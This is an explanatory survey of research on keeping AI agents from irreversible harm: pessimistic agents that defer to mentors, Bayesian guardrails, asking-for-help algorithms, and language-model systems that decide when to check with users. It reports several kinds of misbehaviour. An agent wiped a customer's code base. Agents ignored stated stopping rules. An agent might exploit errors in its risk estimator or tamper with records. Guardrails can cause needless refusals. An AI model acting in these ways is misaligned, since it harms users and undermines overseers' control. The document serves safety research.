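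The losses do not affect which hypotheses stay in the set. The same β would keep the hypothesis whether an irreplaceable archive were worth 9 or 999,000, so the designer has to consider the stakes when setting β. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the harmless possibilities. If the list contained 20,000 slightly different harmless models, each with a probability of about 0.00005, the catastrophic one would be the most probable single model, and even β = 0.5 would keep it.

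### Handing a decision to a mentor

An agent that always plans for the worst has little reason to try anything new, so it may never find out that its fears are unfounded. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action on its behalf. The agent keeps a second list of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates

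- *X*, the reward it would expect if that mentor acted in that world;
- *Y*, the worst-case reward of its own best policy;
- *Z*, a random positive number.

The agent hands the decision to the mentor if *X* > *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is zero. It defers more often when the mentor might gain more over the agent's own cautious policy.

This can take a while when the list includes a rare disaster. If the archive's payoffs of −999 and 1 are rescaled to 0 and 1, leaving the archive alone is worth 0.999. A mentor who deletes a harmless archive gains only 0.001 more. Cohen and Hutter suggest, as one option, drawing *Z* uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent would then defer about once in 2,000 steps and leave the archive alone the rest of the time.

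### What Cohen and Hutter prove

The paper has three main results, which assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy both have some probability at the start.

- In the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's would from the same point.
- The probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero.
- For any event that models of the chosen complexity can recognise, the designer can set β so that the agent will almost certainly never be the one to cause that event for the first time.

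The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even think of it. The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true world-model. The twin agrees with the truth until event *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before *E* happens, nothing the agent observes can favour one of the two models over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set, and any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes *E* first is at least

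$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's starting probability. If that is 0.0001, setting β to 0.9999 guarantees nothing, because the bound is zero. A 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999.

The twin is harder to rule out than the catastrophic hypothesis in the archive example, which reassuring answers make less probable. Under the twin, the user doesn't need the archive and answers accordingly, but deleting it would cause a disaster the user knows nothing about. Reassuring answers are exactly as probable under the twin as under the harmless hypothesis, so they never lower its probability relative to the harmless one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave the archive alone whatever the user says, so the twin can be refuted only if the mentor deletes such an archive and no disaster follows.

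The theorem covers welcome events as well as disasters, so the agent is unlikely to start anything useful that the mentor hasn't done first. Cohen and Hutter sum this up as "pessimists respect precedent". The agent can still improve on what the mentor already does. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, although one earns twice as much as the other. The agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time.

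The results about performance and deferring hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach them. The calculations are also intractable unless the list of models is very simple. But limiting the worst case to plausible models seems necessary. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which Gaskett found that planning for the worst case without such a limit did more harm than good.

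### A cautious hypothesis as a guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that can reject an agent's proposed action. In its example, the members of a committee of wise people hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous may overrule that member. The committee cannot underestimate the danger if it instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any member. Real theories aren't equally credible, so the guardrail also has to account for their probabilities.

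The simpler of their two guardrails looks for a single cautious hypothesis,

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\ P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D),$$

where *D* is the data so far and *x* is the proposed action in its context. This is the hypothesis with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, the cautious hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the true one. They don't say how many observations are enough. An agent that acts on what it learns also breaks the assumption of independence, because its beliefs affect what it observes next.

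Because the guardrail relies on this product, a small change in a hypothesis's predicted chance of harm can reverse its decision. Suppose that deleting an irreplaceable archive always causes harm and deleting any other archive never does. The product is then zero for the harmless hypothesis and positive for the catastrophic one, so the guardrail will never allow the deletion, however many reassuring answers the user gives. If the harmless hypothesis instead predicts a 0.1% chance of some harm, its product is about ten times that of the catastrophic hypothesis. The harmless hypothesis then becomes the cautious hypothesis, and a guardrail that tolerates a 1% chance of harm allows the deletion at once.

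The other guardrail keeps a set of hypotheses. Rank them by their current probability and call the *n*th one *i*<sub>n</sub>. The guardrail keeps it if

$$P(i_n\mid D)\ \ge\ \alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(i_m\mid D),$$

which means that it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis in the set.

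Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis stays in the set at every step and the guardrail never underestimates the harm. The observations need not be independent. For the archive, with a prior of 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.000001.

The guarantee holds because evidence rarely misleads anyone by much. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the true hypothesis's probability to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever rising a hundredfold, people could expect to profit by buying the stock and selling it if it rose that far. So the probability of the true hypothesis has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

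With only two hypotheses, α plays the same role as 1 − β in Cohen and Hutter's rule. The table assumes that the agent keeps asking the user until the guardrail allows it to delete the archive, and that the user's mistakes are independent.

| α | Lead of reassurances needed | Irreplaceable archives deleted | Guaranteed maximum | Average questions if the archive is not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
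| 0.05 | 0 | all | none | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 25% | none | 1.7 |
| 0.00002 | 2 | 6.3% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 4 | 0.4% | 1% | 6.7 |

Keeping the catastrophic hypothesis at the start therefore gives only weak protection. At α = 0.0001, a single reassuring answer removes it, and the agent deletes a quarter of the irreplaceable archives. The third row has the same limit for deletion as the plan with the highest expected payoff. The last row is safer and reduces the average payoff by only about 0.011. But the agent would ask the same 6.7 questions if the loss were only 9, because α does not depend on the size of the loss, unlike the rule that compares probability times loss with the query cost.

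The same set could help prevent tampering with records. Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that differ only in whether harm depends on what really happens or on what the records show. As long as the records are accurate, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the agent cannot learn which is right. With a small enough α, the set is likely to contain both. If tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to falsify the records.

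### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can observe. Some features add 1 to an arm's average reward, but the agent isn't told which, and it starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible combinations. Each reward includes random noise. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward, but the bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and they averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

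The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit *C*. The first uses the true hypothesis, which would be unknown in practice. The second averages over all the hypotheses, the third uses the single cautious hypothesis, and the fourth uses the set defined by α.

The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions when *C* was small but many when *C* was 0.1. That is unsurprising, since a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions at small values of *C*. At larger values it allowed many, and the agent generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

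The results for the set depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at *C* = 0.1 so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall. At intermediate values of α, the set performed much like simple averaging, and sometimes worse, with more explosions and less reward. The single cautious hypothesis was about as restrictive as a set with a low α.

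So the set had no clear practical advantage over averaging. It does come with a guarantee, but the guarantee requires α to be well below the true hypothesis's prior of 1/1,024, where the guardrail is most restrictive. With a larger α, the guardrail still overestimated the danger more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe arms. It usually underestimated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding.

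Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems. Some simple hypotheses, like the twin, fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest using a mentor's demonstrations to limit this problem. They also warn that an agent might learn to exploit errors in a neural network that estimates the risk.

### Traps

Without a mentor, no learning method can guarantee good results when mistakes are permanent. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it chooses action *a*. If it ever chooses *b*, it enters a trap and earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out, because either first action would trap it in one of them. Kosoy points out that learning algorithms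 that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to a mentor. It starts with a finite list of *N* equally probable hypotheses, each covering both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list and delegates if, under even one of them, the mentor would never take that action. An office agent of this kind would leave the decision about the archive to its mentor as long as the catastrophic hypothesis stayed on the list.

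The agent discards a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold η. By the same reasoning as for the stock price, the chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most η*N*, and Kosoy's bound on regret includes a term of this size. With suitable settings, making the horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on average regret per step and only doubles the number of delegations. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent can then do better than a mentor who is safe but usually mediocre.

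The bound is not much use for very rare hypotheses. If all hypotheses start with equal probability, each has a prior of 0.0001 only if there are 10,000 of them. Kosoy's worst-case bound is then uninformative until the horizon exceeds 10<sup>24</sup> steps, ignoring an unspecified constant. The agent might do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Asking for help without a prior

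*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assigns no probabilities to hypotheses. In its model, the agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe then, so the product of the payoffs is its probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period. The agent never observes these payoffs and can only ask a mentor what to do. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

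Instead of a prior, they assume local generalization, which means that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For situations *x* and *x*′,

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where μ is the payoff, π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy and *L* is a constant. The left side is what the agent can lose by doing in *x* what the mentor would do in *x*′.

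This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the correct action in each is unrelated to those in the others. There are far more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the agent makes many. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and *L* is 1. A wrong guess then carries an average risk of 0.000025, but the agent has only about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps.

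The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension or a related measure called the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class includes every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. When they assume a finite VC dimension, they also need the situations to be fairly spread out rather than chosen exactly by an adversary.

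The algorithm keeps weights on candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier situation in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. Learning from the answers keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. As the number of steps grows, both the total regret and the rate of asking approach zero. Ordinary guarantees for learning algorithms ensure only that the average regret approaches zero, which would still allow a few catastrophes.

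Local generalization is a strong assumption in the archive example. If an irreplaceable archive looks exactly like thousands of disposable ones, the agent will treat it as familiar and delete it without asking. The inequality fails here because the distance between the archives is zero but the difference in payoff is enormous. The method protects only against dangers that look unfamiliar, while a list of hypotheses can also include hidden ones.

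### High reward when mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to agents that have to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. The environment never resets, and the agent may be unable to leave some states. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem has the same structure as Kosoy's traps, with Hell as the trap.

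In this setting, it matters how one compares the agent with its mentor. Cohen and Hutter compare them from the agent's current situation. By that standard, an agent that has fallen into Hell is doing as well as possible, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues compare their total rewards from the same starting point, so the agent's regret keeps growing while it is in Hell and the mentor is in Heaven.

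They prove that an algorithm which avoids catastrophe in the sense of the earlier paper also earns nearly as much as the mentor. An agent with that guarantee must reach states about as good as the mentor's and act about as well in them. Its regret over *T* steps is at most *T* + 1 times its regret in the problem of avoiding catastrophe. With the same kind of assumptions as before, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

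$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Both therefore approach zero per step. Unlike Kosoy's result, this one allows an infinite number of states, so the agent need not ever see the same state twice.

The growth rate is a serious practical limitation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the formula gives about 530,000 questions, before any constants. The rate of asking halves only when the number of steps grows about four-million-fold. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely better than asking at every step when *n* is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them. The agent must also fully observe its situation and measure exactly how far that situation is from earlier ones.

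Experiments suggest that recognising unfamiliar situations is difficult even in a simple video game. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes 2026 work with Czempin and others on the game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor to take over for the rest of a level. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability did better, as did asking with a fixed probability at every step. But asking at random in the middle of a level works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, whereas an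 office agent might already have deleted the archive by the time it asked.

The same research agenda lists a 2026 paper by Liaw and Plaut on theoretical guarantees for agents that cannot ask for help.

### If the true hypothesis is missing

Cohen and Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, and Kosoy all assume that the truth has nonzero prior probability. If it has none, no choice of β, α or η will bring it into the set, just as reweighting a sample could not add the court's demand that the designer had overlooked. None of the theorems then applies, and the user's reassurances make the office agent increasingly certain that deleting is harmless. With independent data, as Bengio and colleagues note, the agent's beliefs settle on the hypotheses that predict the data best, but those hypotheses can still be wrong about the harm.

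A longer list is less likely to omit the true hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter suggest a set of world-models so large that assuming it contains the truth is innocuous, but nobody could do the calculations with it. A longer list also gives each hypothesis a smaller prior, so α has to be smaller too. With δ = 0.01, protecting against a hypothesis with a prior of one in a billion requires α below 10<sup>−11</sup>. The same α applies to every other hypothesis, so the office agent would need a lead of 12 reassurances before it could delete the archive. Reaching that lead takes an average of twenty questions, which uses up the entire value of perfect information.

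Plaut and colleagues don't use the prior, but their agent must be given a class of policies that includes the mentor's. If the class leaves out the mentor's policy, the algorithm may never learn to predict the mentor, and the bound on its mistakes no longer holds.

### If the mentor is wrong

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee doesn't cover actions that the mentor chooses, and it lapses once the mentor has caused an event, because the event then has a precedent. The twin predicts zero reward after the event, so the first positive reward rules it out, even if the harm from the mentor's action hasn't appeared yet. Cohen and Hutter also caution against relying on a mentor who watches the agent and intervenes, because people may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

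A mistake by Kosoy's mentor can do more damage than a mistaken reassurance from the archive's user, which later warnings can outweigh. Kosoy's agent treats the mentor as infallible about traps. Under the catastrophic hypothesis, the mentor would therefore never delete such an archive, so seeing the mentor delete one reduces the hypothesis's probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again.

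Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, but they guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor would delete 20 of every 100 irreplaceable archives, an agent that does the same has zero regret. Their mentor also follows a fixed policy, so asking again about the same situation gets the same answer, as with the forgetful user. For high-stakes uses, they want a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

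## How language-model assistants decide whether to ask

The agents in those proofs are given a list of hypotheses. An assistant built on a language model usually has no such list, so when a user types a short request, the model has to think of the possible meanings itself, judge how likely each one is, and predict what the user would answer if asked.

### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their assistant REVOIR, for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. They motivate it partly by irreversible mistakes, citing a 2025 news report that an AI agent from the company Replit had wiped a customer's code base. At each turn, REVOIR takes these steps:

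1. A language model proposes a small set of intents, usually five, that could lie behind the request.
2. The model scores from 0 to 10 how well each intent fits the conversation so far. REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. The model drafts a response and scores it under each intent. The weighted average, minus the cost of the message, is the value of acting.
4. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it plays the part of a user with each intent, answers the question, updates the weights, and scores the response it would then give.
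5. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise acts.

If acting ends the conversation, the two values are

$$V_{\text{act}}(b)=\sum_n w_n\,G(a,\theta_n)-C(a),\qquad V_{\text{ask}}(b)=\sum_n w_n\,V_{\text{act}}(b_n)-C(q)-C(y_n),$$

where *w*<sub>n</sub> is the weight of intent θ<sub>n</sub>, *G* is the score of response *a*, *b*<sub>n</sub> is the belief after the simulated answer *y*<sub>n</sub> to question *q*, and the cost of the answer is averaged over the intents. This is a one-step estimate, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues themselves call it myopic.

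The weights measure how well each intent fits the conversation but ignore how common it is, so they are not quite probabilities. Suppose a user asks an office agent to free some disk space, and the model proposes "the old archive is irreplaceable" as one of five intents. If the request fits all five equally well, that intent gets a weight of 20%, which is 2,000 times its probability in the archive example. Any intent the model doesn't propose gets a weight of zero. Because the model is instructed to give the "most plausible" interpretations, it will probably leave out a one-in-ten-thousand intent, much as a small random sample would.

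REVOIR is less likely than the archive agent to skip a useful question because of a misleading zero estimate of its value. Its simulated users answer according to their intent, so a single answer usually looks decisive. However, REVOIR may give the real answer too much weight. The scoring instructions give an intent 0 out of 10 if any response contradicts it, so one mistaken reassurance could eliminate the catastrophic hypothesis. The estimate could still be misleadingly zero if the agent needed answers to two different questions before it changed its plan. REVOIR asks only when asking is strictly better, so it would skip such a question even if there were no penalty for asking.

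### Ambiguous questions and user corrections

One of REVOIR's two tests uses CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. For example, a question about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street* may refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A language model plays a user who has one meaning in mind, and another model grades the final answer from 0 to 1.

Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. In one version of the test, the assistant's answer ends the conversation. In the other, the user can reject the answer and explain what they meant. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

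| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, highest word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until confident | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
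| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

ReAct is a common design in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, without calculating any values. When the answer was final, a version that took a majority vote over 20 samples scored 0.564, slightly better than REVOIR, but processed more than three times as much text. In the same setting, REVOIR scored higher than every ReAct variant with the larger Llama-3.1-70B and with GPT-5.4-mini. Choosing questions by information gain did about as well in those tests, but with GPT-5.4-mini this method and the confidence cutoff used 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

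REVOIR was the only method that relied on corrections to reduce questions. At the highest word limit, it asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6, and the user made 1.3 corrections. At the lowest limit, total interruptions rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, but REVOIR still asked half as many questions.

REVOIR estimates the value of a correction in advance, using one minus the weight of the most probable intent as the probability that the user will make a correction. An assistant that assigns 99.99% probability to one interpretation therefore puts the chance of a correction at 0.01%. In CondAmbigQA, a correction also repairs the mistake fully, because the assistant can give a better answer. The general definition of REVOIR starts the second attempt from whatever state the first one left, so it could treat a deleted archive as permanently lost, but no question in CondAmbigQA has such consequences.

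The simulated user also knows the intended meaning and checks every answer immediately. Nine human annotators reviewed some of the same conversations and agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 answers. They would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real people may correct assistants less often than the simulation suggests. Acting first and waiting for objections depends on people noticing a missing file before its backup expires, and the test did not measure how many would.

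Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that more reasoning did not lead to more questions. They ran the ReAct agent on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suspect that the models spend the extra effort composing a better answer to the question as they have understood it.

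An assistant can also avoid asking by giving several answers when wrong ones do little harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered immediately, with some reasoning, than with any of the interactive methods tested on it. It listed the actors from several versions of the film, and the grading didn't penalise the extra names. An office agent can't do the same when deciding whether to delete an archive, because it must either delete it or keep it.

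### Breakfast preferences

In the other test, ADAPT, a simulated household robot makes breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The test has 16 people and eight tasks, and the score is the share of the person's preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts cooking, although the methods it was compared with could ask along the way.

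| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR needed about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, and the share of preferences it satisfied was 13 to 15 percentage points higher. Without example profiles, it still satisfied about half of the preferences.

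Much of this success depended on how REVOIR represented its beliefs. The best version keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences. Another version keeps six complete profiles of what a person might want, with the instruction "Drop profiles with very low probability". Without examples, that version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. Separate probabilities are also safer for a rare but important preference, because the agent can assign it a small probability without using one of the six profiles, although the model must still think of the preference first.

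### What REVOIR's tests leave out

REVOIR defines its reward for reaching the user's goal as never negative, and in both tests that reward ranges from 0 to 1. Only the cost term can represent harm beyond a score of zero. That term depends on what the user and assistant do, and not directly on the user's intent, so it can be 999 for deleting one user's archive and 0 for deleting another's only if the two users react differently.

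A scale from 0 to 1 can still represent disasters, since the archive's payoffs can be rescaled to fit it. After rescaling, however, deleting the archive immediately beats leaving it by only 0.0009 on average, a difference that a language model grading from 0 to 10 is unlikely to detect. Perfect information would be worth about 0.0001. The ADAPT test sets a penalty of 0.0005 per question, which was meant to be minimal but exceeds the value of perfect information here, so under that penalty nobody should ever ask about the archive.

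Judging by the scoring rules and task descriptions, neither test includes a rare intent with an exceptional loss. The CondAmbigQA test set pairs 200 questions with 380 intents, and answering for the wrong intent loses at most one point. In ADAPT, each preference counts equally, so ignoring someone's need to avoid dairy would lower the robot's score no more than serving the coffee late. Even if the intents had come from real users, a sample of 380 would contain a one-in-ten-thousand case less than 4% of the time. An assistant that ignored all such cases could therefore get an excellent score.

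### Checking a memory before acting on it

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on losses that depend on the action. It studies agents that store facts from earlier sessions. Suppose an agent remembers a shipping address that it saved sixty days ago. It can probably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, so no score based on the memory alone can distinguish them.

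A natural way to value a check is by how much it reduces the expected loss from the planned action. Wang and colleagues prove that this never works. If the action *a* is fixed and *o* is the result of the check,

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid o]=\mathbb{E}[L(a)].$$

The expected loss after the check, averaged over its possible results, equals the expected loss before it, so the score is always minus the penalty for checking, even if the check is perfectly accurate. The ordinary one-step estimate avoids this because it accounts for the agent choosing a different action after the check, and so gives a perfectly accurate answer its full value.

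Their own system, AMV-Guard, therefore compares decisions. Let *S*(*b*) be the expected loss of the better choice between going ahead and declining, and let *c*<sub>q</sub> be the weighted cost of check *q*. The one-step and two-step scores are

$$\mathrm{VOI}_1(q)=S(b)-c_q-\sum_o P(o)\,S(b_o),\qquad \mathrm{VOI}_2(q)=S(b)-c_q-\sum_o P(o)\,W_1(b_o),$$

where *W*<sub>1</sub> is the value of either stopping or making one further check. This is the Bellman equation for asking, cut off after two questions and written in losses. AMV-Guard makes the check with the highest one-step score and uses the two-step score only if no one-step score is positive. It recalculates after every result. Separate limits on expected loss and on the probability of harm can also force it to decline.

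Looking two steps ahead would correct most of the error in the archive example. If we ignore those separate limits and assume the agent can repeat the question, it would delete the archive after one reassurance and leave it alone once warnings outnumbered reassurances by four. This would save about 75 of every 100 irreplaceable archives, for a net gain of 0.064, compared with 0.077 for the best plan.

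AMV-Guard, however, would start from the wrong probability, because it sets the estimated chance that a memory is wrong to at least 1% before checking begins. Applied to the archive, this floor would make the agent give up on deletion after a single initial warning and otherwise delete only once reassurances outnumbered warnings by four. It would protect nearly every irreplaceable archive but also keep a quarter of the unneeded ones, for an average payoff of about 0.73, compared with 0.9 for deleting without asking.

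Wang and colleagues also prove that, as the stakes rise, a check can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile. With the archive's probability of 0.0001 and a user who is right 80% of the time, one answer has no value for losses below about 2,500, because the agent would delete whatever the user said. Above about 40,000, the agent should decline without asking, because even a reassuring answer would not justify deletion. But the theorem considers only a single check, and several answers together can be worth collecting at losses below or above that range.

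### What the memory tests measured

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment in which agents send messages and change device settings. The researchers changed some facts after the agent had stored them, then tested whether the agent checked them before acting. The test set had 640 cases, each run with three random seeds.

| Method | Harmful actions | Average cost of checks | Actions carried out |
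|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Always check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

These figures exclude cases in which the agent chose the wrong action from the start. When these planning mistakes are included, 7% of AMV-Guard's episodes ended in harm. Its results matched those of an exact planner with the same information, so looking only two checks ahead did not worsen its results here.

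A comparison on the development data isolates the effect of the one-step error. The agent carried out 17% of the safe actions when it used only the one-step score, and all of them when it had the two-step score as a fallback. It took no harmful actions in either case, but the fallback raised the average cost of its checks from 0.06 to 1.21. The one-step error therefore caused needless refusals here, as it does for the archive agent that starts at a probability of 0.005 and never asks. In theory, the same zero estimate can also lead to a reckless deletion, but none occurred in this comparison.

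Another experiment used 2,000 harder cases with overlapping and unreliable checks. The exact planner used more than one check in 38% of them, while an agent with only the one-step score did so in 7%. The exact planner still spent less on checks overall.

When only the size of the loss varied, AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 16% of medium-loss cases and 63% of high-loss cases. It took no harmful actions in high-loss cases but took them in 64% of medium-loss cases, the same rate as a version that ignored the loss. In a second environment, AppWorld, AMV-Guard reduced the cost of checking by 21%, but 7.9% of cases still ended in a harmful action, and it completed slightly fewer tasks than the version with checks chosen in advance.

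Harm is common in these tests. An agent that always went ahead in ToolSandbox would be wrong two times in three, so it would be immediately obvious that it was ignoring the danger. An agent that handled these cases perfectly could still mishandle a one-in-ten-thousand danger, particularly if it can't assign probabilities below 1%.

### Judging the evidence without acting on it

REVOIR and AMV-Guard calculate values outside the language model and use them to choose the next step. A capable model might do this by itself if told the costs. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, using seven agents that answered questions with a search tool. The agents could take eight actions. In some runs the tool failed and returned unrelated paragraphs, either throughout or for a few steps.

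After each search, the researchers asked the model, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to give an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right, but when not forced, it answered only one.

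The researchers also compared agents at the same step of a run. An agent that acts on its judgments should be more likely to answer if it has seen only useless results than if an earlier result was useful. The four open models were instead 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to answer after only useless results. Part of this gap could be due to agents sensibly answering from the earlier useful result, but a separate analysis found that further useless results did not make the smaller models more likely to stop.

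Telling the agents more had little effect on this:

- When the prompt stated the limit of eight actions, the smaller models mostly answered on the last one. Doubling the limit moved their answers to the sixteenth action.
- When it stated a price of 0.05 per search, against 1 for a correct answer, the smaller models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever the evidence.
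- When it stated a rule to stop after five useless results, the models followed it partly or not at all.
- When it showed a running count of useless results, the smaller models still did not stop on the count.

Every model succeeded more often with a failing tool when the program around it enforced the rule by allowing the model only to answer after five useless results in a row. Averaged over all conditions, including those in which the tool worked or recovered, success rose by 0.026 to 0.097 for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

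Most of these agents searched for too long, whereas the archive agent stops too early. They also consulted a tool instead of a person, and a wrong answer lost them only one question. The study therefore provides no direct evidence that agents stop asking too early before a disaster. It suggests that a designer should not rely on a prompt that describes the penalty for asking and the stopping rule, because a model might output a correct warning that the archive could be irreplaceable and then delete it anyway.

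Extra reasoning again changed when an agent stopped, but did not make that decision depend on the evidence. With a failing tool, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions in its reasoning mode, compared with 11% outside it. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model in reasoning mode answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

### A limit on the error rate

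In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe CARE, a system for yes-or-no decisions that aims to ask a human as rarely as possible while keeping the probability of a wrong decision below a chosen tolerance. CARE accepts the AI's decision only if the AI's confidence is above a threshold, which the system adjusts using past human decisions. Otherwise, a human decides. CARE also sends some cases above the threshold to a human because the answers would help with later cases.

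CARE learns from each human decision how the AI's judgments differ from people's, and applies the correction to similar cases. For example, a self-driving car that misreads a pedestrian at one junction will probably make the same mistake at similar junctions. CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the methods it was compared with on four datasets, which covered language, images, driving and robotics.

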